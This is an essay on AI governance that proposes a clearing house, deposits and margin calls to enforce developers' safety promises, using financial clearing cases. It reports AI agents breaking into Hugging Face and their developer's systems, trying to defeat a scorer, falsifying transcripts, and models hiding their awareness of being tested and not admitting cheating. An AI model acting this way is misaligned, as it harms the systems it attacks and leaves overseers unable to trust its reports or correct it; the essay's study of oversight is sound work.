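The clearinghouse would also need to know that the tested model is the one in use. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that screen for hacking in the public version. There are good reasons to test a model that way, but the result describes the model only in that setting. A developer that wanted a good score could test with every safeguard on, then switch some off for its own researchers.

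### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, and some change their behaviour as a result. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and thought this awareness might weaken the evidence.

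A small calculation shows why more runs don't help. Let s be the failure rate in ordinary use and r the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in a test it has recognised. The evaluator then measures

(1 − r)s.

If s is 5% and r is 80%, the measured rate is 1%, and the developer appears to keep its promise. The evaluator's 95% interval is roughly 0.3% to 1.7% with 790 runs, and 0.93% to 1.07% with 79,000. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still only a fifth of s.

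An evaluator who knew r could correct for it by dividing the measured rate by 1 − r. But r is hard to measure. If r could be anything from 50% to 90%, a measured rate of 1% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 10%. One way to estimate r is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may not write its suspicions down. Forkast, reporting on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that the model had learned not to reveal this awareness.

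The models still often misjudge how they are being tested. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tailor its behaviour to the test but completely misjudged which behaviour Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples. The agents in July made a similar mistake. They quickly found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. Much of the damage at Hugging Face came from the agents' efforts to defeat it.

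Asking a model afterwards whether it tried to cheat is not reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the rules had allowed it, and they may have misunderstood the rules.

It might be better to inspect a random sample of the model's ordinary work inside the company than to stage tests, because the model would have no test to recognise. But the evaluator has to trust the records, and the July investigation gives some reason to doubt them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, by making one command look like another. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so METR had to leave much of the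 reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR did not see the model lie in this work, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

The July break-in also shows how late news of a failure can come. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the internal software store the agents used to exchange messages. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and continued the attack until 13 July without OpenAI noticing.

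Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were by then also breaking into. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, nine days after the first commands. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

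Nine days would be quick enough for a clearing house that settled monthly. But this failure had a victim that noticed and went public, and the agents then set off an alarm at their own developer. A model that secretly did forbidden work on its successor would have no victim to report it. Other failures took longer to become public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the attack that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

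The specimen contract requires an evaluator to confirm that monitoring is in place and works when tested. An evaluator who visited OpenAI on 1 July would have found a monitoring system and might well have approved it. Only a determined attempt to defeat the system is likely to reveal its faults. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI making such an attempt. They found vulnerabilities in its monitoring of internal agents as it stood up to 21 July, according to a separate item in Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

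A system that passes such a test may later become unreliable. Axios reported that during the July attacks, the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could catch more than visiting ones do. Amodei's plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Anthropic began with six people from METR in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic aims to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators', according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

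This is probably the best available way to raise q for promises about internal use. An evaluator with a laptop on the company network can notice that researchers have started using an undeclared model. If each of the five developers in the specimen contract had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic in the autumn, the clearing house would need only 12 or 13 people at a time. However, few people have the skills, and some of those who do are likely to get offers from the developers. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

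A developer set on hiding a model could still keep it on machines that the evaluators never see. Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic could drop the check on its computing without penalty, and METR noted that criticising a company's redactions might affect METR's future access. METR wrote in its report on the July attack that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the agreed scope excluded whether its safeguards worked.

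A clearing house could strengthen evaluators' position by writing their access into the membership contract, so that a developer would forfeit money if it withdrew that access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see what METR saw. Members could agree in advance to a similar but narrower arrangement, in which the clearing house's tribunal sees everything while the public and rival developers see only the verdict.

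METR's terms at Anthropic already allow part of this. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Keeping the evidence confidential wouldn't disadvantage an accused developer, because the evidence would be its own data. But its rivals would have to trust any finding that cleared it, and the promise would lose its value to them if they suspected the evaluator of being too friendly to the developer. It would help to use two evaluators who don't see each other's conclusions until both have reported.

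### Who pays the auditor

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free model access during the OpenAI investigation. Anthropic's terms require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

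No such rule applies to auditors in general. The accord leaves each signatory to hire its own, as do most of the laws under discussion. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that an auditor that relies on repeat business has a reason to grade gently, and that a developer can shop around for a lenient one. He compares such auditors with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when issuers chose which agency would rate their securities and the agencies competed by being lenient.

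Weil's examples include California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in this year's session. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot scheme that allows the state to approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. A state can revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but Weil argues that a government able to detect lenient grading would have little need for the auditors.

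Weil's remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also pays when the judgement is wrong. Fire insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. He accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. For an extreme catastrophe, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

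A clearing house could remove part of the conflict of interest by hiring the auditors itself, charging all members for them and assigning them by lot, so that no developer could reward or dismiss its auditor. The clearing house would still not be entirely neutral, because expelling a member would cost it that member's fees. A finding of default could also cost it some of its own capital if the member's deposit didn't cover the loss. Unlike a fire insurer, it would lose money only if a breach was detected. Fixed fees and a separate tribunal would reduce its incentive to overlook breaches, but its own capital should probably not depend on the verdict at all.

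### Promises a clearing house could take on now

Going by what evaluators have managed so far, a clearing house could start with the following.

| Promise | What would settle a dispute | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit auditors for agreed periods, with agreed access | The contract and the auditors' log of refusals | Yes |
| Let the clearing house's evaluator test a model before public release | The evaluator's own records | Yes |
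| Hold back a public release until the model passes | The release itself | Yes |
| Stay below a failure rate in those tests | The test results | Yes, but only as a promise about test scores |
| Stay below a cap on computing power | Cloud bills, or meters in the developer's own data centres | Partly |
| Keep a model without safeguards out of internal use | Embedded evaluators and activity logs | Not reliably |
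| Improve models no faster than an agreed rate | Benchmark scores | No |
| Build models that will not act against their developer | No agreed test | No |

Several of the promises near the top cost a developer little, so developers may keep them without a deposit. The important exception is delaying a public release, which is easy to check and can cost months of sales. Anthropic abandoned this kind of promise under competitive pressure. A first contract could therefore cover public releases and leave internal use, the specimen's harder subject, for later.

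A clearing house could police internal use indirectly by enforcing evaluators' access. Developers would promise to declare every model above the agreed ability level, open their logs to embedded evaluators and allow every scheduled check. The evaluators can easily prove that A refused them entry to a data centre, even though they may not be able to prove that A misused a hidden model. Under such a contract, cancelling a check midway, as Anthropic did, would itself be a breach.

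The forfeit for refusing access would have to match the forfeit for the worst thing the refusal might hide. If misuse cost A $4 billion and locking out the evaluators cost it $50 million, A would lock them out to hide misuse. But a developer sometimes has a good reason to refuse, such as a security emergency or an evaluator who has just taken a job with a rival, and a $4 billion forfeit for a refusal made in good faith would raise f. The contract would need to give the developer a short period, perhaps 48 hours, to preserve the records and ask the tribunal for a different evaluator before the refusal counted as a breach.

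## Margin calls based on uncertain measurements

A clearing house for safety promises could ask a developer for more money whenever an evaluator reported something worrying. An evaluator's report is less certain than a market price, so the clearing house would sometimes ask for money from a developer that had done nothing wrong, and would sometimes ask only after the harm had occurred.

### Three days of calls

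Suppose a smelter has sold a steelmaker 100 tonnes of nickel at $20,000 a tonne, for delivery in three months, and each has posted $200,000 of initial margin. The clearing house values the contract at each day's closing price, and any payment it is owed is due by nine the next morning.

| Day | Closing price per tonne | Smelter's result that day | Initial margin required | Smelter's payment next morning |
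|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $20,500 | −$50,000 | $200,000 | Pays $50,000 |
| Tuesday | $20,200 | +$30,000 | $200,000 | Receives $30,000 |
| Wednesday | $21,700 | −$150,000 | $300,000 | Pays $250,000 |

The smelter loses when the price rises because it has promised to sell at $20,000. Its $50,000 goes through the clearing house to the steelmaker on Tuesday morning, and $30,000 comes back on Wednesday. The third call is much larger because nickel jumped by $1,500 a tonne and the clearing house has raised initial margin for both sides in response to bigger price moves. The steelmaker also owes $100,000 in extra initial margin, so it receives only $50,000 of the smelter's $150,000 loss.

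If the smelter hasn't paid by nine on Thursday, the clearing house can declare a default and look for another seller. It still holds the original $200,000. Wednesday's loss uses up $150,000 of that, so the clearing house loses money if nickel rises by more than another $500 a tonne before it replaces the smelter.

The smelter may be financially healthy. Its nickel has gained as much as its contract has lost, but it can't pay a margin call with metal that it will deliver in three months. A solvent company can therefore default because it is short of cash that morning. It may have less than a day to find the money, because some clearing houses also make calls during the day, according to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by three international committees of regulators.

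### Why a call can make a seller more careful

The deposit covers losses, but a margin call can also change how a member behaves. Biais, Heider and Hoerova worked out how in *Risk-sharing or risk-taking?* (2010; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2016).

In their model, a risk-averse buyer insures an asset with a seller. The seller has assets of her own worth A, which return R per dollar if she manages them carefully. Nobody else can see whether she does. If she is careless, she saves B per dollar of assets, but her assets return R per dollar only with probability p and otherwise become worthless, in which case limited liability means she doesn't have to pay the buyer. (1 − p)R is assumed to be greater than B, so she would be careful if she had sold no insurance.

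After they sign, but before she decides how careful to be, everyone sees some news about the buyer's asset. Let T be the payment she now expects to make. Being careful earns her AR − T, and being careless earns her p(AR − T) + BA. She is careful if

T ≤ A[R − B/(1 − p)].

Economists call the right side her *pledgeable income*, P. It is the most she can promise to pay without losing her reason to be careful. Bad news about the buyer's asset raises T. If T rises above P, she stops taking care, because she would bear the whole cost of care while the buyer would get part of the benefit.

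A margin call makes her turn a fraction α of her assets into cash and deposit it where she can't touch it. She saves nothing by neglecting cash she doesn't control, and she loses it to the buyer if she fails. The condition becomes

T ≤ αA + (1 − α)P,

which is easier to meet as long as A is greater than P.

For example, let A be $100 million, R 1.1, p 0.8 and B 0.1, so that P is $60 million. Bad news raises T to $70 million. She would now earn $40 million by managing carefully and $42 million by managing carelessly. If the buyer calls $25 million of margin, she earns $37.5 million either way, so the call is just large enough. The call costs $2.5 million in lost returns on that cash.

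Biais and colleagues found that the buyer should call margin only after bad news. A careful seller always gets the margin back, so the call works entirely through her incentives. Without margin, the buyer must accept either less insurance after bad news or a seller who might fail, and he may well choose the second if failure is unlikely. But margin also protects the buyer when the seller fails, so he may tolerate a careless one. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they apply this to clearing houses, which can insure members against one another's failure but must preserve members' incentive to prevent risk.

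The news in the model is about the buyer's asset. The seller can't cause it or hide it, and nobody can infer from it whether she has been careful. These assumptions fail for a safety promise. If an evaluator finds that developer A's shutdown procedure doesn't work, the news is about A's own conduct, and A may have been careless for months already. A can improve the news by behaving better or by deceiving the evaluator. The margin call also becomes an accusation against A, whereas Wednesday's call didn't imply that the smelter had done anything wrong.

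Cash margin is also less effective in A's case, because A can hand over $1 billion and keep running the same model, whereas the seller's margin came out of the assets she might have neglected. To copy that mechanism, the clearing house would have to take away something A needs for the breach, such as access to the model.

The theory applies better to news about how much a developer would gain from a breach (G). Suppose a university shows how a slightly more capable model could do most of a laboratory's research. G then rises for every developer. This news is public and outside their control, and a larger deposit would restore their reason to comply, but all five would have to raise the money on the same day.

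### A ladder for the specimen contract

When new evidence concerns a member's conduct, the clearing house could raise the amount at stake in steps instead of basing the whole decision on one result. The terms below are invented. They start from the $4 billion deposit that would deter a breach worth $2 billion if 60% of members who breached and 10% of honest members forfeited it.

1. Every quarter, an evaluator tests A's monitoring, shutdown procedure and protection of its model's weights.
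2. If the result is poor, the clearing house calls for another $1 billion within two business days. It tells only A and the tribunal.
3. Within two weeks, another evaluator, who hasn't seen the first one's conclusions, tests the same safeguards by a different method.
4. If A passes, the clearing house returns the $1 billion with interest. If A fails again, the tribunal hears the case, and A forfeits all $5 billion if it finds a breach.

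If A doesn't pay the $1 billion in time, it is in default whatever the state of its safeguards.

This payment differs from variation margin. The steelmaker was entitled to the money at once because it had gained what the smelter lost. When A does badly in a test, nobody has gained anything yet and A may be innocent, so the clearinghouse has to hold the money for now.

The extra $1 billion would raise the largest breach that the deposit deters from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Closer inspection might raise it more. If the prospect of a second test increased the chance of catching a breach from 60% to 90% without causing more wrongful forfeitures, the original $4 billion deposit would deter breaches worth up to $3.2 billion. Most of the ladder's value therefore probably comes from the retest rather than the margin call.

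### How often the alarm would be wrong

Suppose that an honest developer has a 5% chance of failing each quarterly test by bad luck. Five developers take 20 tests a year between them, and if they all keep their promises, the chance that they pass all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance of at least one wrongful margin call in a given year, and the average is one per year.

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose that a developer is in breach in 2% of quarters, that a test catches 60% of breaches, and that the two evaluators' mistakes are independent. The table shows the expected results of 20,000 tests, which is equivalent to testing the five developers every quarter for 1,000 years.

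| | Developer in breach | Developer honest | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
| Fails the first test | 240 | 980 | 20% |
| Fails the second test too | 144 | 49 | 75% |

Only about one alarm in five comes from a breach. A clearing house that took the whole deposit after a single failed test would punish an honest developer four times out of five. After two failures, the odds are three to one that A is guilty, which is good reason for a hearing but still weak evidence for taking $5 billion.

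The second test allows some guilty developers to keep their deposits, because a developer in breach has only a 36% chance of failing both tests in a given quarter. This hardly matters for a breach that lasts all year, because A goes through the procedure four times and has an 83% chance of failing both tests at least once. An honest developer's chance of doing so is about 1% a year, compared with 19% if one failure were enough. The deposit needed to deter a year-long $2 billion breach is about $2.5 billion under either rule, so the retest prevents nearly all the wrongful forfeitures without requiring a larger deposit. A breach that lasts a single quarter is harder to deter, and would need a deposit about 54% larger with the retest than without it.

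The benefit of a second test depends on the two evaluators making different mistakes. Suppose A keeps its logs in an unusual format that both evaluators tend to misread. If an honest developer that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, 490 honest developers reach the tribunal along with the 144 guilty ones. The share in breach is then 23%, barely higher than after the first test. The second evaluator should therefore use a different method. For example, if the first evaluator read the monitoring records, the second could try to defeat the monitoring.

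The same figures show why the clearing house can't size the call as it would for nickel. If an alarm raises the chance that A is in breach from 2% to 20%, A's expected liability under the original specimen's $400 million forfeit rises by about $71 million. A market-style call would be for that amount, which is far too little to influence a developer that could gain $2 billion.

The publicity from a wrongful margin call could cost an honest developer far more than the call itself. Locking up $1 billion for two weeks costs A only about $1.5 million at 4% a year. A 1% fall in the value of a company as large as Anthropic is a loss of $15 billion, so one leaked false alarm might do more harm than several forfeitures. Keeping the call secret would help, although a listed company might have to tell its shareholders.

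### How developers would respond

A developer that expects a poor result to cost it money has a reason to avoid producing one. Suppose A's staff discover that its monitoring has been failing, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out. If A hides the fault, it has a 10% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $400 million. If reporting the fault leads only to a margin call and a retest, A does better to report it. But if reporting brings a 20% chance of forfeiting $5 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, and A does better to hide the fault.

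When a developer promptly reports its own fault, the clearing house should therefore not use the report as grounds for forfeiture. This amnesty needs limits, because otherwise A could breach all quarter and confess the day before the evaluator arrived. The contract could protect only reports made within, say, three days of anyone at A discovering the fault, and exclude faults that A created deliberately. The tribunal would then have to establish what A's staff knew and when, which is difficult but familiar work for lawyers.

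Developers would also prepare for the test. If the evaluator rehearses the same shutdown every quarter, A will become very good at it but may learn nothing about stopping a model that has copied itself to another data centre. Changing the test each time would reduce this problem, but a new test has no record of how often honest developers fail it, so the clearing house would be demanding $1 billion based on a guessed false-alarm rate. Trying out each new test on all five developers for a quarter, with no money at stake, would give it some idea of the rate, although five results are very few. The trial would also show developers the test, so they could prepare for it before it counted.

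A margin call might weaken the safeguards it was meant to protect. A company with losses as large as OpenAI's might have to cut spending to meet a $1 billion call. Its contracts for computing power are hard to cancel, but it can postpone a security project at short notice. The call would arrive just when the developer needed engineers and equipment to repair its safeguards.

The contract could instead let A meet the call by taking the model out of use until the retest. This needs no cash, reduces what A can gain from a breach, and is the closest option to Biais and colleagues' margin, which takes assets out of a careless seller's hands. Embedded evaluators would have to confirm that the model was off. But a rich developer would probably pay the $1 billion and keep running the model, because two weeks of its work could easily be worth more than $1.5 million. For models above some higher level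 of ability, the contract might allow only suspension.

### When all the calls come at once

Margin calls are hardest to meet when everybody gets one at the same time. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread and markets fell, daily variation margin calls by clearing houses rose from about $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March, according to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO. Initial margin requirements grew by about $300 billion over the month, or roughly 40%. Most of that increase came from more volatile prices, which raised the margin required under the clearing houses' formulas, rather than from members taking larger positions.

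Regulators call such rules *procyclical* because they require more money when it is already scarce. Most members and clients paid, and clients generally avoided selling assets in a hurry, partly because central banks had supported the funding markets. Initial margin on derivatives outside clearing houses stayed fairly stable in the same weeks, because the standard formula for those contracts is conservative in calm times and adjusts slowly. The review recommended more work in six areas, including transparency and preparation for large calls. The final reports in January 2025 proposed ways to make margin requirements more predictable and simplify how firms process them (IOSCO, 2025).

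The nickel market came closer to disaster two years later. Three-month nickel on the London Metal Exchange opened at just under $30,000 a tonne on Monday 7 March 2022 and closed at $50,300, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025) to the exchange. Margin calls had reached a record $3.5 billion the previous Friday, and Monday morning's call set a new record of $5.1 billion. Several members paid late, and one call was still outstanding at the end of the day.

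The price reached $101,365 by 6:08 on Tuesday morning, then fell back to about $80,000. At that level the next margin calls would have totalled about $20 billion and probably put several members in default, but the clearing house never made the calls. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15 and later cancelled every trade since midnight, worth an estimated $12 billion according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). The investment firm Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued. Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023) reports that the exchange told the court it had both the power and a duty to unwind the trades. The exchange won the case, and Elliott's appeal failed.

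Much of the pressure came from large positions that traders had built up in private deals outside the exchange, which could not see them. The conference slides *Risk-sharing or risk-taking?* (Biais, Heider and Hoerova, 2011) had described a similar danger. A seller can quietly take over other sellers' obligations and gamble that limited liability will protect her, so someone such as a clearing house needs to watch for the build-up and demand initial margin from her.

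The London Metal Exchange now requires weekly reports of off-exchange positions. It introduced daily price limits of 15% shortly after the nickel crisis, according to City A.M.'s *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*. The exchange announced that its two-year reform programme included a review of the balance between initial margin, extra margin for concentrated positions and the default fund. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls on extreme price movements.

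Safety calls could arrive together if, for example, one developer's accident made evaluators suspicious of all five, or a breakthrough doubled the gain from a breach. In the second case, each developer's deposit would have to rise from $4 billion to $8 billion, and the clearing house would ask for $20 billion at once, as much as the nickel calls that never went out.

False alarms could also coincide. If all five developers used the same monitoring software and a faulty test gave them all the same result, the chance of any wrongful call in a year would fall from 64% to 19%. But each false alarm would then trigger a call on all five, so the average would still be one wrongful call a year, with five calls coming together about every five years.

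A clearing house can't easily declare all its members in default, because it would have no members left. If all five developers said they couldn't pay, the clearing house would be under great pressure to postpone the call or find fault with the evaluator, much as the exchange cancelled the trades rather than let the $20 billion fall due. Developers would foresee this, so the threat of a call would have little effect on them.

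Mass calls can also do harm by making members sell assets to pay them. Biais, Heider and Hoerova (2020), in *Variation margins, fire sales, and information-constrained optimality*, extended their earlier model to many sellers. Each seller who meets a call pushes down the price of the assets that the others must sell, so the others raise less cash and can credibly promise less. The result is still efficient, meaning that a planner who also couldn't see the sellers' conduct couldn't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Investors who buy the cheap assets gain from the bad news, and they can sell the original buyers insurance against it in advance.

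That depends on a market for such insurance. An earlier version of *Variation margins, fire sales, and information-constrained optimality* concluded that margin calls are inefficiently high if the investors can't trade with the buyers beforehand. AI developers are probably in this position. They would raise cash by selling shares or giving up computing capacity, and I know of no investor who has agreed in advance to pay them if an accident lowers the price of both. The most likely buyers of the capacity are other developers, who would be facing margin calls of their own.

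The simplest protection is to require a larger deposit at the start and make fewer margin calls. A permanent deposit of $5 billion would cost each developer $40 million a year more than one of $4 billion. The ladder's wrongful calls would cost an honest developer about $300,000 a year on average, but they would come at bad moments. For a company like Anthropic, $40 million a year is a small price for never having to find $1 billion in two days. The clearing house could then keep the retest and drop the margin call, at least for alarms about a single developer.

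### Can a call arrive before an irreversible act?

A late margin call on nickel causes a financial loss that can be repaid, but no payment can undo the theft of model weights or remove what a successor learned when A trained it with a forbidden model.

Suppose a breach starts at a random point in the quarter and leads to irreversible damage a month later. A quarterly test has a one-in-three chance of falling within that month and catches 60% of breaches, so the alarm comes in time in only 20% of cases. If the clearing house waits two weeks for the retest before acting, it has grounds to act in time in about 6% of cases.

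Monthly tests raise the chance of a timely first alarm to 60%, and weekly tests raise it to about 97% if each has an independent chance of catching the breach. But with a 5% false-alarm rate, testing five developers every week produces 13 false alarms a year, and the staff handling them would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Even with instant detection, a margin call might come too late to stop an attack. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. If a clearing house had issued a margin call at the first command and allowed two days for payment, the money would have been due at about the time the attack ended. The threat of forfeiture might influence people who are deciding whether to run a risky model, but it does not stop a model that is already outside its developer's control.

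A margin call works better before the act, as with initial margin. The clearing house could require tests at fixed points during training and call for the full deposit when a model first scored, say, 80% of L, the ability level at which the specimen contract starts to apply. The developer could not use the model outside an isolated environment until it had paid and an evaluator had approved the safeguards. Because the call would depend on what the model can do, it would not imply any suspicion of the developer. It would also come just before the temptation grows. A developer might try to hold the score down, or train the model from well below 80% of L to well above L between tests, so the test points would have to be close together.

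Accidents and thefts happen without such warning. Stopping them takes an automatic control, such as one that cuts a model's network access when it tries to reach an outside system. The nickel exchange's automatic control was a set of price bands that rejected trades too far from recent prices. On the Tuesday morning the bands kept blocking orders, and traders complained. The overnight staff in Hong Kong, who believed their job was to let genuine trades through, widened the bands several times and switched them off at about 4:49, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Nickel rose from $60,000 to over $100,000 in the next 80 minutes. The staff had not told the senior managers, who learned about a day later that the bands were off. A developer's engineers would be under similar pressure to switch off a control that kept interrupting useful work, so the contract should require the evaluator's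 consent to switch it off.

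## Sharing the loss when a member fails

Unmet margin calls triggered all three clearing-house failures in the 50 years to 2018, according to *CCP failures* (2018), a note from the Bank for International Settlements. A clearing house survives a missed call only if it can find the money the failed member owed, and much of that money may have to come from the other members.

### The layers of the waterfall

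As in the miller's default, the clearing house covers the loss first with the failed member's own money, then with a slice of its own capital (known as junior capital or "skin in the game"), and then with the other members' contributions to the default fund. If the fund runs out, most rulebooks let the clearing house demand more money from each surviving member, up to a limit.

Regulators size these resources by imagining a very bad day. SEC rules require some clearing houses to be able to withstand the default of the two groups of members to which they have the largest exposures, in "extreme but plausible market conditions". For simpler markets the usual minimum is the single largest. If S is the loss a member would cause on such a day and M is the margin it has posted, a fund that covers two members must satisfy

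F ≥ (S₁ − M₁) + (S₂ − M₂),

where members 1 and 2 are the ones with the largest shortfalls. The answer depends heavily on what the clearing house considers plausible.

### Nasdaq Clearing, September 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet through Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 it widened by €5.56. The largest one-day change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the clearing house had set its margin model to cover about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Aas could not meet that day's margin call in full, and Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning. It invited four of its 166 commodity members to bid for his contracts in a closed auction.

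The winning bid left a loss of €114 million after Aas's collateral was used up, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

| Order | Whose money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aas's margin and fund contribution | Not public in 2018 | All of it |
| 2 | Nasdaq Clearing's junior capital | €7 million | €7 million |
| 3 | Other members' commodity default fund | About €160 million | €107 million |
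| 4 | Nasdaq Clearing's senior capital | About €19 million | Nothing |
| 5 | A further fund shared by all its markets | Not stated | Nothing |
| 6 | Members' promises to pay more | Not stated | Nothing |

(BIS put the commodity fund at €166 million. Nasdaq Clearing told each member to replace about 68.2% of its contribution, which implies a fund of €157 million.)

The waterfall worked, in that everyone Aas owed was paid and all the members had topped up the fund by the following Monday. But companies that had nothing to do with Aas lost 15 times as much as the clearing house that had admitted him and set his margin. European rules tie junior capital to a quarter of the clearing house's own regulatory capital, so the junior capital's size depended little on how much the members stood to lose.

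The size of Aas's account was also little warning, because his contracts made up less than 5% of the initial margin in the commodity market. BIS noted that Nasdaq Clearing had given him a 50% discount on the assumption that the two electricity prices would keep moving together. Nasdaq Clearing charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, where his contracts would be expensive to sell.

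Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later found "obvious and significant deficiencies" in the clearing house's membership requirements and in how it checked that members met them. Aas was the only individual among the commodity members (Finansinspektionen, *Warning and administrative fine*, 2021). The regulator fined the clearing house 300 million kronor, which an appeal court cut to 250 million, and the case ended in 2023 (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). The regulator also found an error in the margin calculations but did not establish that it caused the loss (Finansinspektionen, 2021). In a separate decision, it found deficiencies in the size of the default fund, but closed the case because the company had a plan to fix them (Finansinspektionen, *Investigation concerning risk management*, 2021).

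Nasdaq Clearing responded by committing another 200 million kronor (€19 million) of its own money, to be used before the members' money. It first described this as a 90-day measure, but in December it extended the measure until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018). Its parent company, Nasdaq, told investors that it also took a $23 million charge to give money back to members who joined a voluntary relief programme. By September 2021 that programme and the expected recovery from Aas amounted to about 80% of the original loss, according to a later Nasdaq filing.

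An AI clearing house would have to choose its own "extreme but plausible" accident with much less evidence than Nasdaq Clearing had. Nasdaq Clearing had seven years of daily prices for a contract that anyone could value, and its model still underestimated the day's price move by more than a quarter.

### Who watches the members

Members who share losses have less reason to care whom they deal with. In *Clearing, Counterparty Risk, and Aggregate Risk*, Biais, Heider and Hoerova (2012) worked out how far the sharing should go. Pooling can fully insure members against a misfortune that strikes one of them, because the others can pay, but not against one that strikes them all. If a shared misfortune would be serious, members need partners that can survive it, and finding such partners takes effort. The clearing house can't see whether a member makes that effort, so it has to leave each member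 exposed to some of the loss if its partner fails.

Novation weakens members' reason to watch one another, since its appeal is that the merchant can stop worrying about the miller. In *The Design of a Central Counterparty*, Kuong and Maurin (2022) consider having the clearing house watch everyone instead. In their model, investors pair off to insure one another, and each may neglect its own assets. Watching a partner makes the partner's promise more reliable, but it costs money and nobody else can see whether it is being done. A clearing house that takes over the watching therefore needs a reason to do it properly.

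Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year if the clearing house watches it and a 10% chance if not, and that watching costs $10 million per developer. If the clearing house receives a flat fee, it can save $50 million by doing nothing. Suppose instead that the five members pay a bonus only in years without a default. The chance of such a year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, with watching and 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, without it. The bonus has to be at least

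$50 million / (0.904 − 0.590) ≈ $160 million.

On average the clearing house would receive $144 million, $94 million more than its costs. The members can recover that surplus by requiring it to put up $94 million of its own money, which it loses if any member defaults, and by cutting the bonus to about $65 million. The clearing house would still have about $160 million at stake on getting through the year without a default, but it would make no excess profit.

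Money that disappears at the first default is in effect the most junior layer of the waterfall, and Kuong and Maurin find that this is the cheapest way to motivate the clearing house. A small capital stake like Nasdaq Clearing's €7 million therefore does not prove carelessness, since fees that depend on avoiding defaults can provide the same incentive. Monitoring several members together also costs less per developer. With a single developer, the same calculation gives a bonus of $125 million and a surplus of over $112 million, compared with a surplus of $19 million per developer when there are five.

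Kuong and Maurin conclude that large markets are better served by a clearing house that monitors its members, and small ones by members monitoring one another. They also find that sharing losses is worthwhile only when the market is large and collateral is neither very cheap nor very expensive. If collateral is cheap, two parties can post enough of it to each other. A market of five AI developers is very small, which favors members monitoring one another. But rivals can't easily inspect one another's laboratories, which is an argument for having a third party do it.

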